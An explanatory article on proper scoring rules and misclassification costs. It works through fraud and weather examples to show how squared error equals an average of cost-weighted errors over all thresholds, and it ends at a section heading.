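# Proper scoring rules and squared error as a substitute for unknown misclassification costs

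## What are misclassification costs, and which scores reward honest probabilities?

A probabilistic classifier is a model that gives each case a probability of belonging to a class, for example that a payment is fraudulent or that a patient has a disease. Someone then uses the probability to decide whether to act, such as by blocking the payment or ordering a biopsy. A false positive, or false alarm, means acting when there is no fraud or disease. A false negative, or miss, means not acting when there is. Misclassification costs are the harms from these two mistakes, in money, health or anything else people care about, and they are seldom equal.

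A developer who knows the misclassification costs can train the classifier to keep their total low. When the costs are not yet known, as is often the case, developers usually train on a proper scoring rule and apply the costs afterwards. A proper scoring rule is a loss function on which no forecast does better, on average, than the true probability. Examples include squared error, which weather forecasters call the Brier score, and log loss, the standard loss in logistic regression.

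### From two costs to a threshold

Take a bank that screens card payments for fraud. If it blocks a legitimate payment, the annoyed customer costs it $20. If it lets a fraudulent payment of $180 through, it bears the loss. For the moment, suppose correct decisions cost nothing. A payment of that size arrives, and its probability of being fraudulent is p. Blocking it costs $20 with probability 1 − p, so 20(1 − p) on average. Approving it costs 180p on average. Blocking is at least as cheap when

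20(1 − p) ≤ 180p, which rearranges to p ≥ 20/200 = 0.1.

At p = 0.3, blocking costs $14 on average and approving costs $54, so the bank should block the payment even though it is probably legitimate. At p = 0.08, blocking costs $18.40 on average and approving costs $14.40, so the bank should approve it.

The same steps work for any pair of costs. Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive and C_FN for the cost of a false negative. Acting is the better choice when C_FP(1 − p) ≤ C_FN·p, that is, when

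p ≥ c, where c = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The number c is the cost ratio, and it is also the threshold. Dividing both costs by their sum changes only the unit of account, so a false positive can simply cost c and a false negative 1 − c. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, set the problem up this way, and so do most later writers. In the bank's case the two costs become 0.1 and 0.9. (A cost ratio of 0.1 means that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, not ten times. It is easy to slip here.)

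Misclassification costs don't have to be measured in money. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers, and diagnostic tests* derives the same number from how many men a urologist would biopsy to find one with high-grade prostate cancer. If the answer is at most ten, the urologist accepts nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer found. The urologist therefore treats delaying a diagnosis as nine times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, and c is again 0.1.

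The cost ratio also gives a way to grade a classifier. Let y be the outcome, 1 for fraud and 0 for a legitimate payment, and let q be the model's forecast, which may differ from the true probability p. The cost-weighted error at c is the average over all cases of

- c, if y = 0 and q ≥ c (a false positive),
- 1 − c, if y = 1 and q < c (a miss),
- 0 otherwise.

Suppose that 1,000 payments of $180 include 20 frauds. With a threshold of 0.1, the bank blocks 60 payments, 15 of which are fraudulent. The 45 false positives cost $20 each and the 5 misses cost $180 each, for a total of $1,800. The cost-weighted error is (45 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.9)/1,000 = 0.009, which is the loss per payment, $1.80, divided by $200. A bank that approved everything would make 20 mistakes instead of 50 but lose $3,600.

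### The full cost table

Correct decisions can have costs and benefits too. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, handled the general case with a table of four entries, one for each combination of action and true class. Add C_TP for the cost of acting correctly and C_TN for the cost of correctly leaving a case alone. Acting now costs (1 − p)C_FP + p·C_TP on average, and not acting costs (1 − p)C_TN + p·C_FN. Collect the terms in p and 1 − p, and acting is at least as good when

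p ≥ (C_FP − C_TN) / [(C_FP − C_TN) + (C_FN − C_TP)].

This is the old formula with each cost replaced by the difference between the cost of the mistake and the cost of the right decision for the same kind of case. Elkan requires both differences to be positive, but a careless cost table can violate this condition. If blocking a legitimate payment were no worse than approving it, the best policy would be to block everything, whatever the model's forecasts.

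Elkan's own example is card fraud, with benefits in place of costs. For a payment of x dollars:

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Block | +20 | −20 |
| Approve | −x | +0.02x |

Stopping a fraud earns the bank something because it may prevent further fraud, and approving a good payment earns a 2% fee. Entering these benefits in the formula as negative costs gives a threshold of (20 + 0.02x)/(40 + 1.02x). For the $180 payment the threshold is 0.106, close to the result from the simple version with two costs. The threshold depends on the size of the payment, and is 0.34 for a $20 payment and 0.038 for a $1,000 payment.

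The cost table has four entries, but the decision depends only on the threshold computed from them, so different tables can lead to the same decisions. A widely used set of German credit data comes with a table in which refusing a good borrower costs 1, lending to a bad one costs 5, and both correct decisions cost 0. Elkan objects that the entries do not share a baseline. A refused loan produces the same cash flow whoever the applicant was, so the two entries for refusing should be equal. This inconsistency makes the table's totals wrong. One customer of each of the four kinds leaves the bank 4 worse off, since one loan earns 1 and another loses 5. Four customers who borrow and repay leave it 4 better off. The difference is 8, but the table gives 6.

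The objection is right about totals, but it doesn't affect the choice between two lending policies on the same applicants. The formula uses only the two differences, which are 1 and 5 under either bookkeeping method, so the bank should refuse anyone whose risk of default is 1/6 or more. This is why the theory can use just c and 1 − c without changing any decision.

Software does not adjust the decision threshold to the costs by itself. The documentation of scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, uses the same credit data in *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* to warn that the default threshold of 0.5 is "most likely not optimal" when costs differ. At 0.5 the bank would lend to an applicant with a 40% risk of default and lose 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 on average.

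### Why the costs are missing at training time

A developer who knows c in advance can train for that one threshold, but for several ordinary reasons c isn't always known.

One model often serves users who face different error costs and so compare the same probability with different thresholds. Sharma (2026) starts from this situation in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*. *Decision curve analysis for quantifying the additional benefit of a new marker* describes a doctor who would order cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test for heart disease, for a younger and healthier patient at a risk of 15%. At that threshold, a missed case counts as about six times as harmful as an unnecessary procedure (85/15 is 5.7). An older, sicker patient might want the procedure only at 35%, where a missed case counts as less than twice as harmful. A model trained for only one of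 these thresholds would work badly for the other patient.

Costs also vary from case to case and from year to year. In the fraud table the threshold depends on the size of the payment, and the developer cannot know the size of future payments. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (Elkan, 2001), a message to a data-mining newsletter, presents Elkan's joint work with Bianca Zadrozny on this situation, in which the user has to estimate both the costs and the probabilities for new cases. Costs can also change over time. If the bank moves to a clumsier identity check that raises the cost of a false alarm from $20 to $45, c rises from 0.1 to 45/225 = 0.2, even though the payments and the fraudsters have not changed.

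Sometimes people also disagree about the costs, and no fact can settle the disagreement. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, give the examples of criminal sentencing, where wrongful imprisonment must be weighed against wrongful release, and prostate cancer screening. In screening, a miss can mean death, a false alarm can lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, and patients weigh these harms differently. Many people would accept that a missed disease is worse than an unnecessary treatment, as *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) assumes for many decisions of this kind. That puts c below one half but doesn't give a specific value to train on.

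We can avoid these problems by training the model to estimate p without using the costs, then comparing the estimate with c once someone supplies it. Elkan recommends much the same approach even when the costs are known, with the model learning from the training data as given and the best decision then computed from the probabilities. This approach depends heavily on the quality of the probabilities, because the rule "act when p ≥ 0.1" refers to the true p, and the user sees only q.

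### What a forecast of 30% has to mean

At a minimum, q should be calibrated, meaning that forecasts agree with observed frequencies. In the standard example, from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the events given a 30% probability happen in the long run. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) checked 85 early rain forecasts and found that it had rained only about half the time when the forecast was 80% or higher. A user who acts at q ≥ 0.8 on such forecasts is really acting at p ≥ 0.5 or so. If the mismatch is regular, the user can measure it and correct for it (recalibration). Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, though. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that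 day.

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a grading system that would not tempt forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", that is, into announcing something other than what they expected because it would score better. The proposal was to score each forecast by its squared distance from what happened. In Brier's illustration it rained on 3 occasions out of 10, and the best forecast to repeat on every occasion was exactly 0.3. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so the 0.42 in the paper for that forecast is 0.21 in the form that people now use for two classes.)

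Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy, who designed the Lisp programming language, with the first clear statement, in 1956, of the general property that a score rewards honest probabilities. The word "proper" apparently comes from a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, according to Gneiting and Raftery (2005) in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Proper scores have long been used outside meteorology. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting tournament, grades its participants on the Brier score, and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

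### Proper and strictly proper

A scoring rule is a function S(q, y) that gives a loss to the forecast q once the outcome y is known. If the true probability is p, the expected loss from forecasting q is

L(p, q) = p·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·S(q, 0).

The rule is proper if L(p, p) ≤ L(p, q) for every p and q, so that forecasting the true probability always achieves the lowest expected loss. It is strictly proper if the true probability is the only forecast that achieves it. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) give the definition in this form in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, where lower scores are better. Gneiting and Raftery instead have forecasters maximise a reward, but the definitions are equivalent.

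Under a proper scoring rule, a human forecaster who believes the probability is p cannot expect to do better by announcing anything else. A classifier has no beliefs to misreport, so propriety matters because it affects which forecasts training produces. Suppose some payments look the same to the model, with the same amount, shop and hour, and a share p of them is fraudulent. The model has to give them all one forecast q, so its average loss on the group is L(p, q). Minimising a strictly proper rule therefore drives q to p in every group, provided that the model is flexible enough to set q separately for each group and has enough data. Otherwise, different proper rules can lead to different models.

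The following figures are expected losses for a case with p = 0.3. The last column is the error rate (one minus accuracy) with the usual cutoff of 0.5.

| Forecast q | Squared error | Log loss | Absolute error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 1.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

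If an event's true probability is 0.3, expected squared error and log loss are lowest for a forecast of 0.3, while expected absolute error is lowest for a forecast of 0. The expected error rate is the same for every forecast below one half.

### Squared error and log loss

For squared error, S(q, y) = (y − q)², and the expected loss is

L(p, q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Differentiate with respect to q:

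dL/dq = −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2(q − p).

The derivative is negative while q is below p, zero at q = p and positive above it. So q = p is the only minimum, whatever p is, and squared error is strictly proper. Multiplying out the expected loss shows the same thing another way:

L(p, q) = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term is the loss that remains even with a perfect forecast, because the outcome itself is uncertain. At p = 0.3 it equals 0.21, the lowest figure in its column. The training data contain only outcomes of zero or one, not p, but training on (y − q)² has the same effect as training on the squared distance to p, because their expected values differ only by the second term, which does not depend on the forecast.

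Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so

L(p, q) = −p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q),

dL/dq = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / [q(1 − q)].

The denominator is positive for any q strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign again depends only on q − p, and log loss is also strictly proper. It differs from squared error in how steeply the loss rises on either side of the minimum. The factor 1/[q(1 − q)] grows without bound as q approaches 0 or 1, and a forecast of exactly 0 for something that then happens gets an infinite loss.

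Buja and colleagues show that a smooth loss is proper exactly when the derivative of its expected value is (q − p) times some factor that is never negative. Each choice of factor gives a different proper rule, so there are infinitely many.

### Why absolute error fails

Absolute error, |y − q|, looks at least as natural as squared error, and it goes badly wrong. Its expected value is

L(p, q) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q,

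which is a straight line in q. A straight line has no minimum in the middle. If p is below one half the line slopes upward and the best forecast is 0; if p is above one half it slopes downward and the best forecast is 1. (At exactly one half every forecast ties.) With p = 0.3, the honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.42 and a flat "no" has 0.30. Gneiting and Raftery find the same defect in what they call the linear score, which simply pays forecasters the probability, or probability density, that they gave to what happened. The linear score has what they call "intuitive appeal", and it still pays forecasters to exaggerate.

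A model trained to minimise absolute error, and flexible enough to do so fully, predicts 0 for a payment with a 30% chance of fraud. Because 0 is below the bank's threshold of 0.1, the bank approves the payment at an expected cost of $54, when blocking it would have cost $14 on average. The bank cannot correct the forecasts afterwards, because payments with a 2% and a 45% chance of fraud both get a forecast of 0.

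Squared and absolute error are the cases r = 2 and r = 1 of the power loss |y − q|^r. For r above 1, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

p(1 − q)^(r−1) = (1 − p)q^(r−1).

Setting q = p in the first-order condition and cancelling gives (1 − p)^(r−2) = p^(r−2), which holds for every p only when r = 2. For r at or below 1, the best forecast is 0 or 1, so those rules aren't proper either. Squared error is therefore the only proper rule in the family, as Buja and colleagues point out.

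How far off are the others? Solving the equation for the best forecast gives

q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)]^(1/(r−1)).

When p = 0.3, the best forecast is about 0.40 with r = 3 and about 0.16 with r = 1.5. Powers above 2 pull forecasts towards one half, and powers below 2 push them towards 0 or 1. The distortion is proportionally largest for small probabilities, which are the ones that matter when c is small. Under cubed error, a payment with a true fraud risk of 1.2% gets a forecast of 10%, so the bank would block it, spending about $20 to avoid an expected loss of about $2.

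Some improper scores can be corrected. The distortion from cubed error is one-to-one, so a user who knows about it can undo it by squaring the forecast odds. Buja and colleagues make a similar correction to exponential loss, which underlies boosting (a method that adds up many simple classifiers). The output that minimises exponential loss is half the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and converting that output back to a probability turns the loss into a proper scoring rule. This kind of correction works only when different values of p lead to different outputs, so it fails for absolute error.

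### Why accuracy is proper but not strictly proper

Accuracy is the share of cases that the classifier gets right when it predicts the more likely class. The corresponding loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and its average is the error rate. If the true probability of the positive class is p and the forecast is q, the expected loss is p when q is below one half and 1 − p otherwise. When p = 0.3, the honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.3, and no forecast has a lower one, but forecasts of 0.01 and 0.49 do just as well. The honest forecast also minimizes the expected loss for every other p, so the rule is proper, but it is not strictly proper because other forecasts can tie with it.

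The lowest achievable expected loss is the same under accuracy and absolute error, 0.3 in this example. Under absolute error, forecasting the true probability does not achieve it. Under accuracy it does, but so do very many other forecasts, including 0.01 and 0.49. A bank with a threshold of 0.1 would approve at 0.01 and block at 0.49.

Researchers nonetheless mostly report accuracy. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers at two of them, the general machine-learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, with a share above 50%. The Brier score's share was below 15% and log loss's below 5%. The survey covers how researchers evaluate models, not how they train them, and Flores and colleagues note that people rarely optimise accuracy directly and usually train on squared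 error or log loss. So a developer may well train a model with a strictly proper rule and then choose between versions of it by accuracy, which ignores most of the information in the model's probabilities.

The error rate is twice the cost-weighted error at c = ½, where both mistakes cost one half. At other values of c, the expected loss likewise depends only on which side of c the forecast falls. At c = 0.1 and p = 0.3, every forecast of 0.1 or more has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and every forecast below 0.1 has 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. These are the bank's $14 and $54 divided by 200. They differ by 0.2, the distance between p and c. In general, a forecast on the opposite side of c from p has an expected loss |p − c| higher than a forecast of p would have, and a forecast on the same side as p has no extra loss. Sharma calls this extra loss the excess cost.

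A cost-weighted error depends only on which side of the threshold c the forecast falls. It is proper for every c but strictly proper for none. However, a forecast that differs from the true probability p is on the wrong side of every c between the two, so a loss that adds up the cost-weighted errors over all values of c penalizes any difference on average. Squared error is this sum, up to a factor of two, with every value of c weighted equally.

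## Why is squared error an average of costs over all cost ratios?

Ten market stallholders who all see a forecast of a 30% chance of rain can illustrate the link between squared error and misclassification costs. Each has to decide whether to pay for a cover, and their cost ratios are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. Each puts up a cover if the forecast is at or above their own ratio, so the first three do and the other seven don't.

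If it rains, the first three people decided correctly and lose nothing. The other seven went without covers and lose 1 − c each, which is 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The total is 2.45, so the average cost is 0.245 per person. The squared error of the forecast is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, exactly twice the average cost. If it stays dry, the first three lose 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 on covers they didn't need. The average cost is then 0.045 per person and the squared error is 0.3² = 0.09, again twice as much.

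### The proof for squared error

Now let c take every value from 0 to 1 instead of ten values. For a fixed forecast q, a user with cost ratio c acts if c ≤ q.

If y = 0, acting is a false positive and costs c. Users with c above q do nothing and pay nothing. Adding up the cost over all c gives

∫_0^q c dc = q²/2.

If y = 1, not acting is a miss and costs 1 − c. Users with c at or below q act and pay nothing, so the sum is

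∫_q^1 (1 − c) dc = (1 − q)²/2.

Because y is either 0 or 1, both results equal (y − q)²/2, half the squared error. The values of c cover an interval of length 1, so the sum over c is also the average over c. The order of averaging makes no difference, so the mean squared error on a whole data set is twice the average, over all c, of the cost-weighted error.

The error is squared because a larger error both leads more users to take the wrong action and raises their average loss. When y = 0 and the forecast goes from 0.2 to 0.4, twice as many users take the wrong action, and their average loss doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Plotted against c, the cost of a forecast q is a triangle with base q and height q, so its area is q²/2.

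### Two forecasters over five days

Here are a cautious and a bold weather forecaster, with the cost of each forecast added up over all c.

| Day | Outcome | Cautious forecast | Its cost over all c | Bold forecast | Its cost over all c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain | 0.6 | 0.080 | 0.9 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Dry | 0.4 | 0.080 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 3 | Dry | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| 4 | Rain | 0.4 | 0.180 | 0.05 | 0.451 |
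| 5 | Dry | 0.4 | 0.080 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Average | | | 0.109 | | 0.097 |

The mean squared errors are 0.218 for the cautious forecaster and 0.195 for the bold one, twice the averages in the last row. The bold forecaster therefore does better on average over c, despite the bad miss on day 4, but some users would do better with the cautious one. A user with c = 0.15 who follows the cautious forecaster covers up every day and has three false alarms, for an average cost of 0.09 a day. If the same user follows the bold forecaster, one false alarm and one costly miss bring the average to 0.20 a day. At c = 0.45 the bold forecaster is better, with an average cost of 0.11 a day compared with 0.20 for the cautious one.

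The cautious forecaster has a lower cost at every c between 0.05 and 0.25. Above 0.25, the bold forecaster's cost is lower or equal. Over the five days, the cautious forecaster's total advantage in the low range is 0.106, and the bold forecaster's in the high range is 0.165. Squared error weights every c equally, so it favours the bold forecaster.

Which of two real forecasts is better can also depend on the user's threshold. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, compared the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's official thunderstorm probabilities with the automated ones that its meteorologists start from. The official forecasts were at least as good for most thresholds but worse for users who act at probabilities between 22% and 29%. Meteorologists regularly kept the probabilities just below 30%, which helped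 users with higher thresholds but hurt those with thresholds just under 30%.

### Other weights give the other proper scoring rules

Nothing in the proof requires every c to count equally. Give each cost ratio a weight w(c), zero or positive, and add up again:

S(q, 0) = ∫_0^q c·w(c) dc,

S(q, 1) = ∫_q^1 (1 − c)·w(c) dc.

By the mixture theorem, any choice of weights on the cost ratios produces a proper scoring rule. Under some technical conditions, every proper scoring rule also comes from some choice of weights, apart from added constants. The rule is strictly proper if every interval of cost ratios, however short, has positive weight.

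For the first half, consider a case with true probability p, where acting is the lower-cost choice exactly when c ≤ p. A user who sees the forecast q acts when c ≤ q. If q = p, every user takes the lower-cost action, so no other forecast can do better under any weighting of the users. If q differs from p, the users whose c lies between p and q take the wrong action, and each has an excess cost of |p − c|. With p = 0.3, q = 0.5 and equal weights of 1, these excess costs add up to (q − p)²/2 = 0.02.

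The second half runs the other way, from the rule to its weights. Suppose that S is proper and smooth, and write S′ for its derivative with respect to the forecast. The expected loss p·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·S(q, 0) has its minimum at q = p, so its derivative there is zero:

p·S′(p, 1) + (1 − p)·S′(p, 0) = 0.

Rearranging gives

S′(p, 0)/p = −S′(p, 1)/(1 − p).

Call this common value w(p). Then S′(q, 0) = q·w(q) and S′(q, 1) = −(1 − q)·w(q), and integrating both gives back the two formulas for S. Substituting them into the derivative of the expected loss gives (q − p)·w(q). So the weight function is the same never-negative factor that Buja and colleagues use to characterise smooth proper losses. (If w were negative around some q, the expected loss would fall as the forecast moved away from p, and the rule wouldn't be proper.)

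This also makes the weights easy to find. For squared error, S(q, 0) = q². Its derivative is 2q, and dividing by q gives w = 2 for every c.

In a proper scoring rule, the penalty for events therefore determines the penalty for non-events, or vice versa. Absolute error has a penalty of 1 − q when the event happens and q when it doesn't, and it isn't proper. If we keep the penalty of 1 − q for events, its derivative is −1, so w(q) = 1/(1 − q) and the matching penalty for non-events is −log(1 − q) − q. At q = 0.9 this is 1.40, compared with 0.9 under absolute error, and the steeper penalty removes the incentive to exaggerate. Brümmer and Doddington (2013), in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, tested this new rule, multiplied by two, for software that recognises speakers by their voices.

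In *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules*, Pruss (2026) proves the same for rules with jumps. Any reward for when the event happens can be part of a proper rule, as long as it never falls as the forecast rises. It then determines the reward for when the event doesn't happen, up to a constant, except at a forecast of exactly 1, where there is a little more freedom.

### Who proved what

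The theorem took more than twenty years to reach its present form. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) wanted students taking school tests to report how sure they were of each answer, under a marking scheme that rewarded only honest reports. For questions with two possible answers, they found the necessary and sufficient condition for such a scheme, which gave them a way to generate what they called a "virtually inexhaustible" number of schemes. Their condition was already an integral, but it did not involve the costs of decisions.

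Leonard Savage, in a 1971 paper on eliciting people's probabilities, interpreted the variable under the integral as a rate of substitution, roughly the price at which a person would exchange a sure payment for a bet on the event. Savage also gave a second form of the theorem, which many statisticians now use. Take a convex function φ, one that curves upward, and set

S(q, y) = φ(y) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(y − q).

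The loss is the gap, at the outcome y, between the curve φ and its tangent line at the forecast q. For squared error, φ(t) = t². With costs c and 1 − c, this form and the weighted average over cost ratios are the same theorem, because the weight w is the second derivative of φ. The more sharply the curve bends at c, the more that cost ratio counts. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) points out that Savage deliberately excluded log loss because it can be infinite. Later versions of the theorem allow it.

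Schervish (1989) introduced the interpretation in terms of decisions in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, while looking for a way to compare two forecasters on their past records. The method includes all proper scoring rules and all simple two-action decisions as special cases, and the variable of integration is the cost ratio of such a decision. Schervish's integral covers every left-continuous proper rule, and a countable sum of integrals covers the rest. This distinction doesn't matter for any loss in common use.

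Buja and colleagues brought the result into machine learning, and David Hand later rediscovered it independently. In *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, Reid and Williamson (2009) treated cost-weighted errors as "primitives" from which many other quantities in statistics can be built. The term fits because adding two proper rules gives another proper rule, and the cost-weighted errors are the ones that can't be split any further.

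### The weights of the standard losses

The table gives the weight functions of the usual losses for costs c and 1 − c. The last two columns give the weight at c = 0.1 and c = 0.01 as a multiple of the weight at c = 0.5.

| Loss | Weight w(c) | Beta parameters α = β | At c = 0.1 | At c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting loss | ½·[c(1 − c)]^(−3/2) | −½ | 4.6 | 127 |
| Log loss | 1/[c(1 − c)] | 0 | 2.8 | 25 |
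| Squared error | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A rule between squared error and accuracy | c(1 − c) | 2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Error rate (accuracy) | 2 at c = ½, none elsewhere | infinity | 0 | 0 |

Boosting loss is exponential loss converted to the probability scale. The loss is √[(1 − q)/q] if the event happens and √[q/(1 − q)] if it doesn't. Its weights rise towards 0 and 1 even faster than those of log loss. Accuracy, by contrast, has all its weight at 0.5, so it gives forecasts of 0.01 and 0.49 the same score.

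The third column refers to a family of weights that Buja and colleagues proposed,

w(c) = c^(α−1)·(1 − c)^(β−1),

which has the shape of the Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Constant factors aside, it contains every loss in the table. As α = β rises from −½, the weights near 0 and 1 shrink and those in the middle grow. At α = β = 100, about 95% of the weight lies between 0.43 and 0.57, and the loss is nearly the error rate. The rule with α = β = 2 has simple formulas as well: it charges q³/3 − q⁴/4 for a non-event, with 1 − q in place of q for an event. Unequal α and β move the weight to one side, so a developer can build a tailored loss around the thresholds that matter in an application.

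For log loss the total weight is infinite, yet the loss is usually finite. A false alarm at a very small c costs only c, so its cost times the weight 1/[c(1 − c)] stays close to 1 as c approaches 0. A miss at a very small c costs nearly 1, so its weighted cost is about 1/c, and the integral of 1/c down to 0 is infinite. A forecast of 0.001 leads to a miss only when c is above 0.001, so the integral stops there. A forecast of exactly 0 leads to a miss at every c, so the loss is infinite if the event happens.

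This happened in a comparison of solar flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues analyse. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better mean squared error than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but its log loss was infinite while Trinity's was 0.587. The economist Reinhard Selten thought that a score on which a mistaken zero is "an unforgivable sin" reflects an unacceptable value judgment.

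The weights also explain why log loss and squared error rank the two weather forecasters differently. The cautious forecaster has the lower mean log loss, 0.63 against 0.71, but the higher squared error. The costs at each c are the same under both scores, but log loss gives much more weight to the range from 0.05 to 0.25. Over the five days, the cautious forecaster's log-loss-weighted cost is 1.18 lower than the bold forecaster's in that range and 0.79 higher above 0.25.

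*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a study of ways to combine several probabilities into one, includes a numerical check of the identity for log loss. In one of its betting games, a bettor who simply averaged the probabilities fell short of the ideal by 0.0891 bits per round. Adding up the excess costs over all thresholds with the log-loss weights gave the same 0.0891 bits.

### What "uniform" assumes

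The uniform average behind squared error assumes, among other things, that every c between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Half of all cases then have c between 0.25 and 0.75, where neither mistake is more than three times as bad as the other. A miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm in only 10% of cases, and more than 99 times as bad in only 1%. That is an odd mix of users for cancer screening or fraud detection. A later section covers what to do when some ratios are more likely than others.

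Log loss weights cost ratios uniformly on a different scale. Flores and colleagues rewrite it as an integral over the log-odds of c, the logarithm of c/(1 − c), in which every value has the same weight. Since c/(1 − c) is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, each tenfold change in this ratio gets the same weight. The range where a miss is 10 to 100 times as bad as a false alarm therefore gets as much weight as the range where it is 1 to 10 times as bad. Squared error gives the first range only about a fifth as much weight as the second.

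The average also assumes that the two costs add up to the same total at every c. Some decisions meet this assumption. Suppose a farmer can protect a crop worth $1,000 against frost, at a price that changes from night to night. Compared with perfect foresight, protecting it on a mild night wastes the price of protection. Failing to protect it on a frosty night loses $1,000 minus that price, which the farmer would have paid anyway. The two costs always add up to $1,000. If the price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, a 30% forecast before a frost costs the farmer $245 on average.

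Flores and colleagues trace this set-up to a 1922 paper on weather warnings. They find the same structure in prostate cancer screening, where patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree about the side effects of treatment. They add that the interpretation holds only if treatment costs the same whether or not the patient is ill, and a missed case is equally bad in every scenario.

The bank that screens payments is in a different position. A false alarm always costs it $20, and the cost of a miss varies with the size of the payment. At cost ratio c the two costs then add up to $20/c, which is $40 at c = 0.5 and $400 at c = 0.05. The general rule is that the weight at c is the total of the two costs there times how likely that c is. If every c is still equally likely, the weights are proportional to 1/c, and the loss per payment, in units of one false alarm, is

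S(q, 0) = q and S(q, 1) = −log q − (1 − q).

This is the mirror image of the repaired absolute error. A forecast of 0.95 for a legitimate payment costs the bank 0.95 × $20 = $19 on average, because 95% of the possible thresholds lead it to block the payment. A forecast of 0.05 for a fraud costs it $40.91 on average, although both forecasts have a squared error of 0.9025.

The weights also depend on which quantity is spread evenly. If the cost of a miss, rather than c, is spread evenly from $20 to $380, c runs from 0.5 down to 0.05. A rise in the miss cost from $20 to $60 moves c from 0.5 to 0.25, but a rise from $340 to $380 moves it only from 0.056 to 0.05. Many of the possible costs therefore fall at small values of c, where a miss also costs more. The weights become proportional to 1/c³, so c = 0.05 counts 1,000 times as much as c = 0.5.

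For a bank whose false alarms always cost $20, squared error is still exactly right only if c has probability density 2c, which makes large values of c likelier than small ones. Under that density, there is a 1% chance that a miss costs at least nine times as much as a false alarm, which is implausible for card fraud.

The average assumes that each user acts at the threshold c that matches their costs. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) states this condition for Schervish's theorem. Suppose instead that users ignore their costs and all act at 0.5, the default in most software. A false alarm costs c, which averages ½ over all c, and a miss also averages ½, so the average cost is half the error rate. With two errors in five days at that threshold, the cautious forecaster's average cost rises from 0.109 to 0.20, while the bold forecaster's rises only from 0.097 to 0.10.

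Users who act at c still have to treat the forecasts as true probabilities. If the forecasts are badly calibrated, these users make avoidable mistakes, and squared error includes the cost of those mistakes.

### The factor of two

The constants depend on how a paper scales the costs. With costs of c and 1 − c, the uniform average of the cost-weighted errors is half the squared error, and a weight of w = 2 gives squared error. Dimitriadis and colleagues use costs of 2c and 2(1 − c), as do Loveday and colleagues. With these costs, a weight of 1 gives squared error, a weight of 1/[2c(1 − c)] gives log loss, and the cost-weighted error at c = ½ is the error rate.

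Several papers mix up costs of c and 1 − c with costs of 2c and 2(1 − c). Flores and colleagues use costs of c and 1 − c, but their theorem equates squared error with the average cost, while the proof in their appendix ends with twice the average. Buja and colleagues use the same costs and drop constants, so they list the weight of squared error as 1 instead of 2. Dimitriadis and colleagues equate the weight with the second derivative of Savage's φ. This is right for costs of c and 1 − c, but they use doubled costs, so the weight should be half the second derivative.

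Brümmer and Doddington use a third scale, with costs of 1/c for a miss and 1/(1 − c) for a false alarm, and spread the weights over the log-odds of c. On that scale the weights of squared error peak at equal costs. Their Beta parameters are one higher than those of Buja and colleagues, so squared error has α = β = 2 and log loss has α = β = 1, the parameters of a flat Beta density. Squared error is the same loss on every scale, so calling its weights "uniform" means little unless the scale of the costs is given.

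The constant factor of two doesn't change which model has the lower squared error, but it matters when converting a score into money. If the bank's two costs always add up to $200, every c is equally likely, and the mean squared error is 0.03, the average loss is $200 × 0.03 / 2 = $3 per payment. Omitting the factor of two would give $6.

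## When is the substitute as good as training on the true costs?

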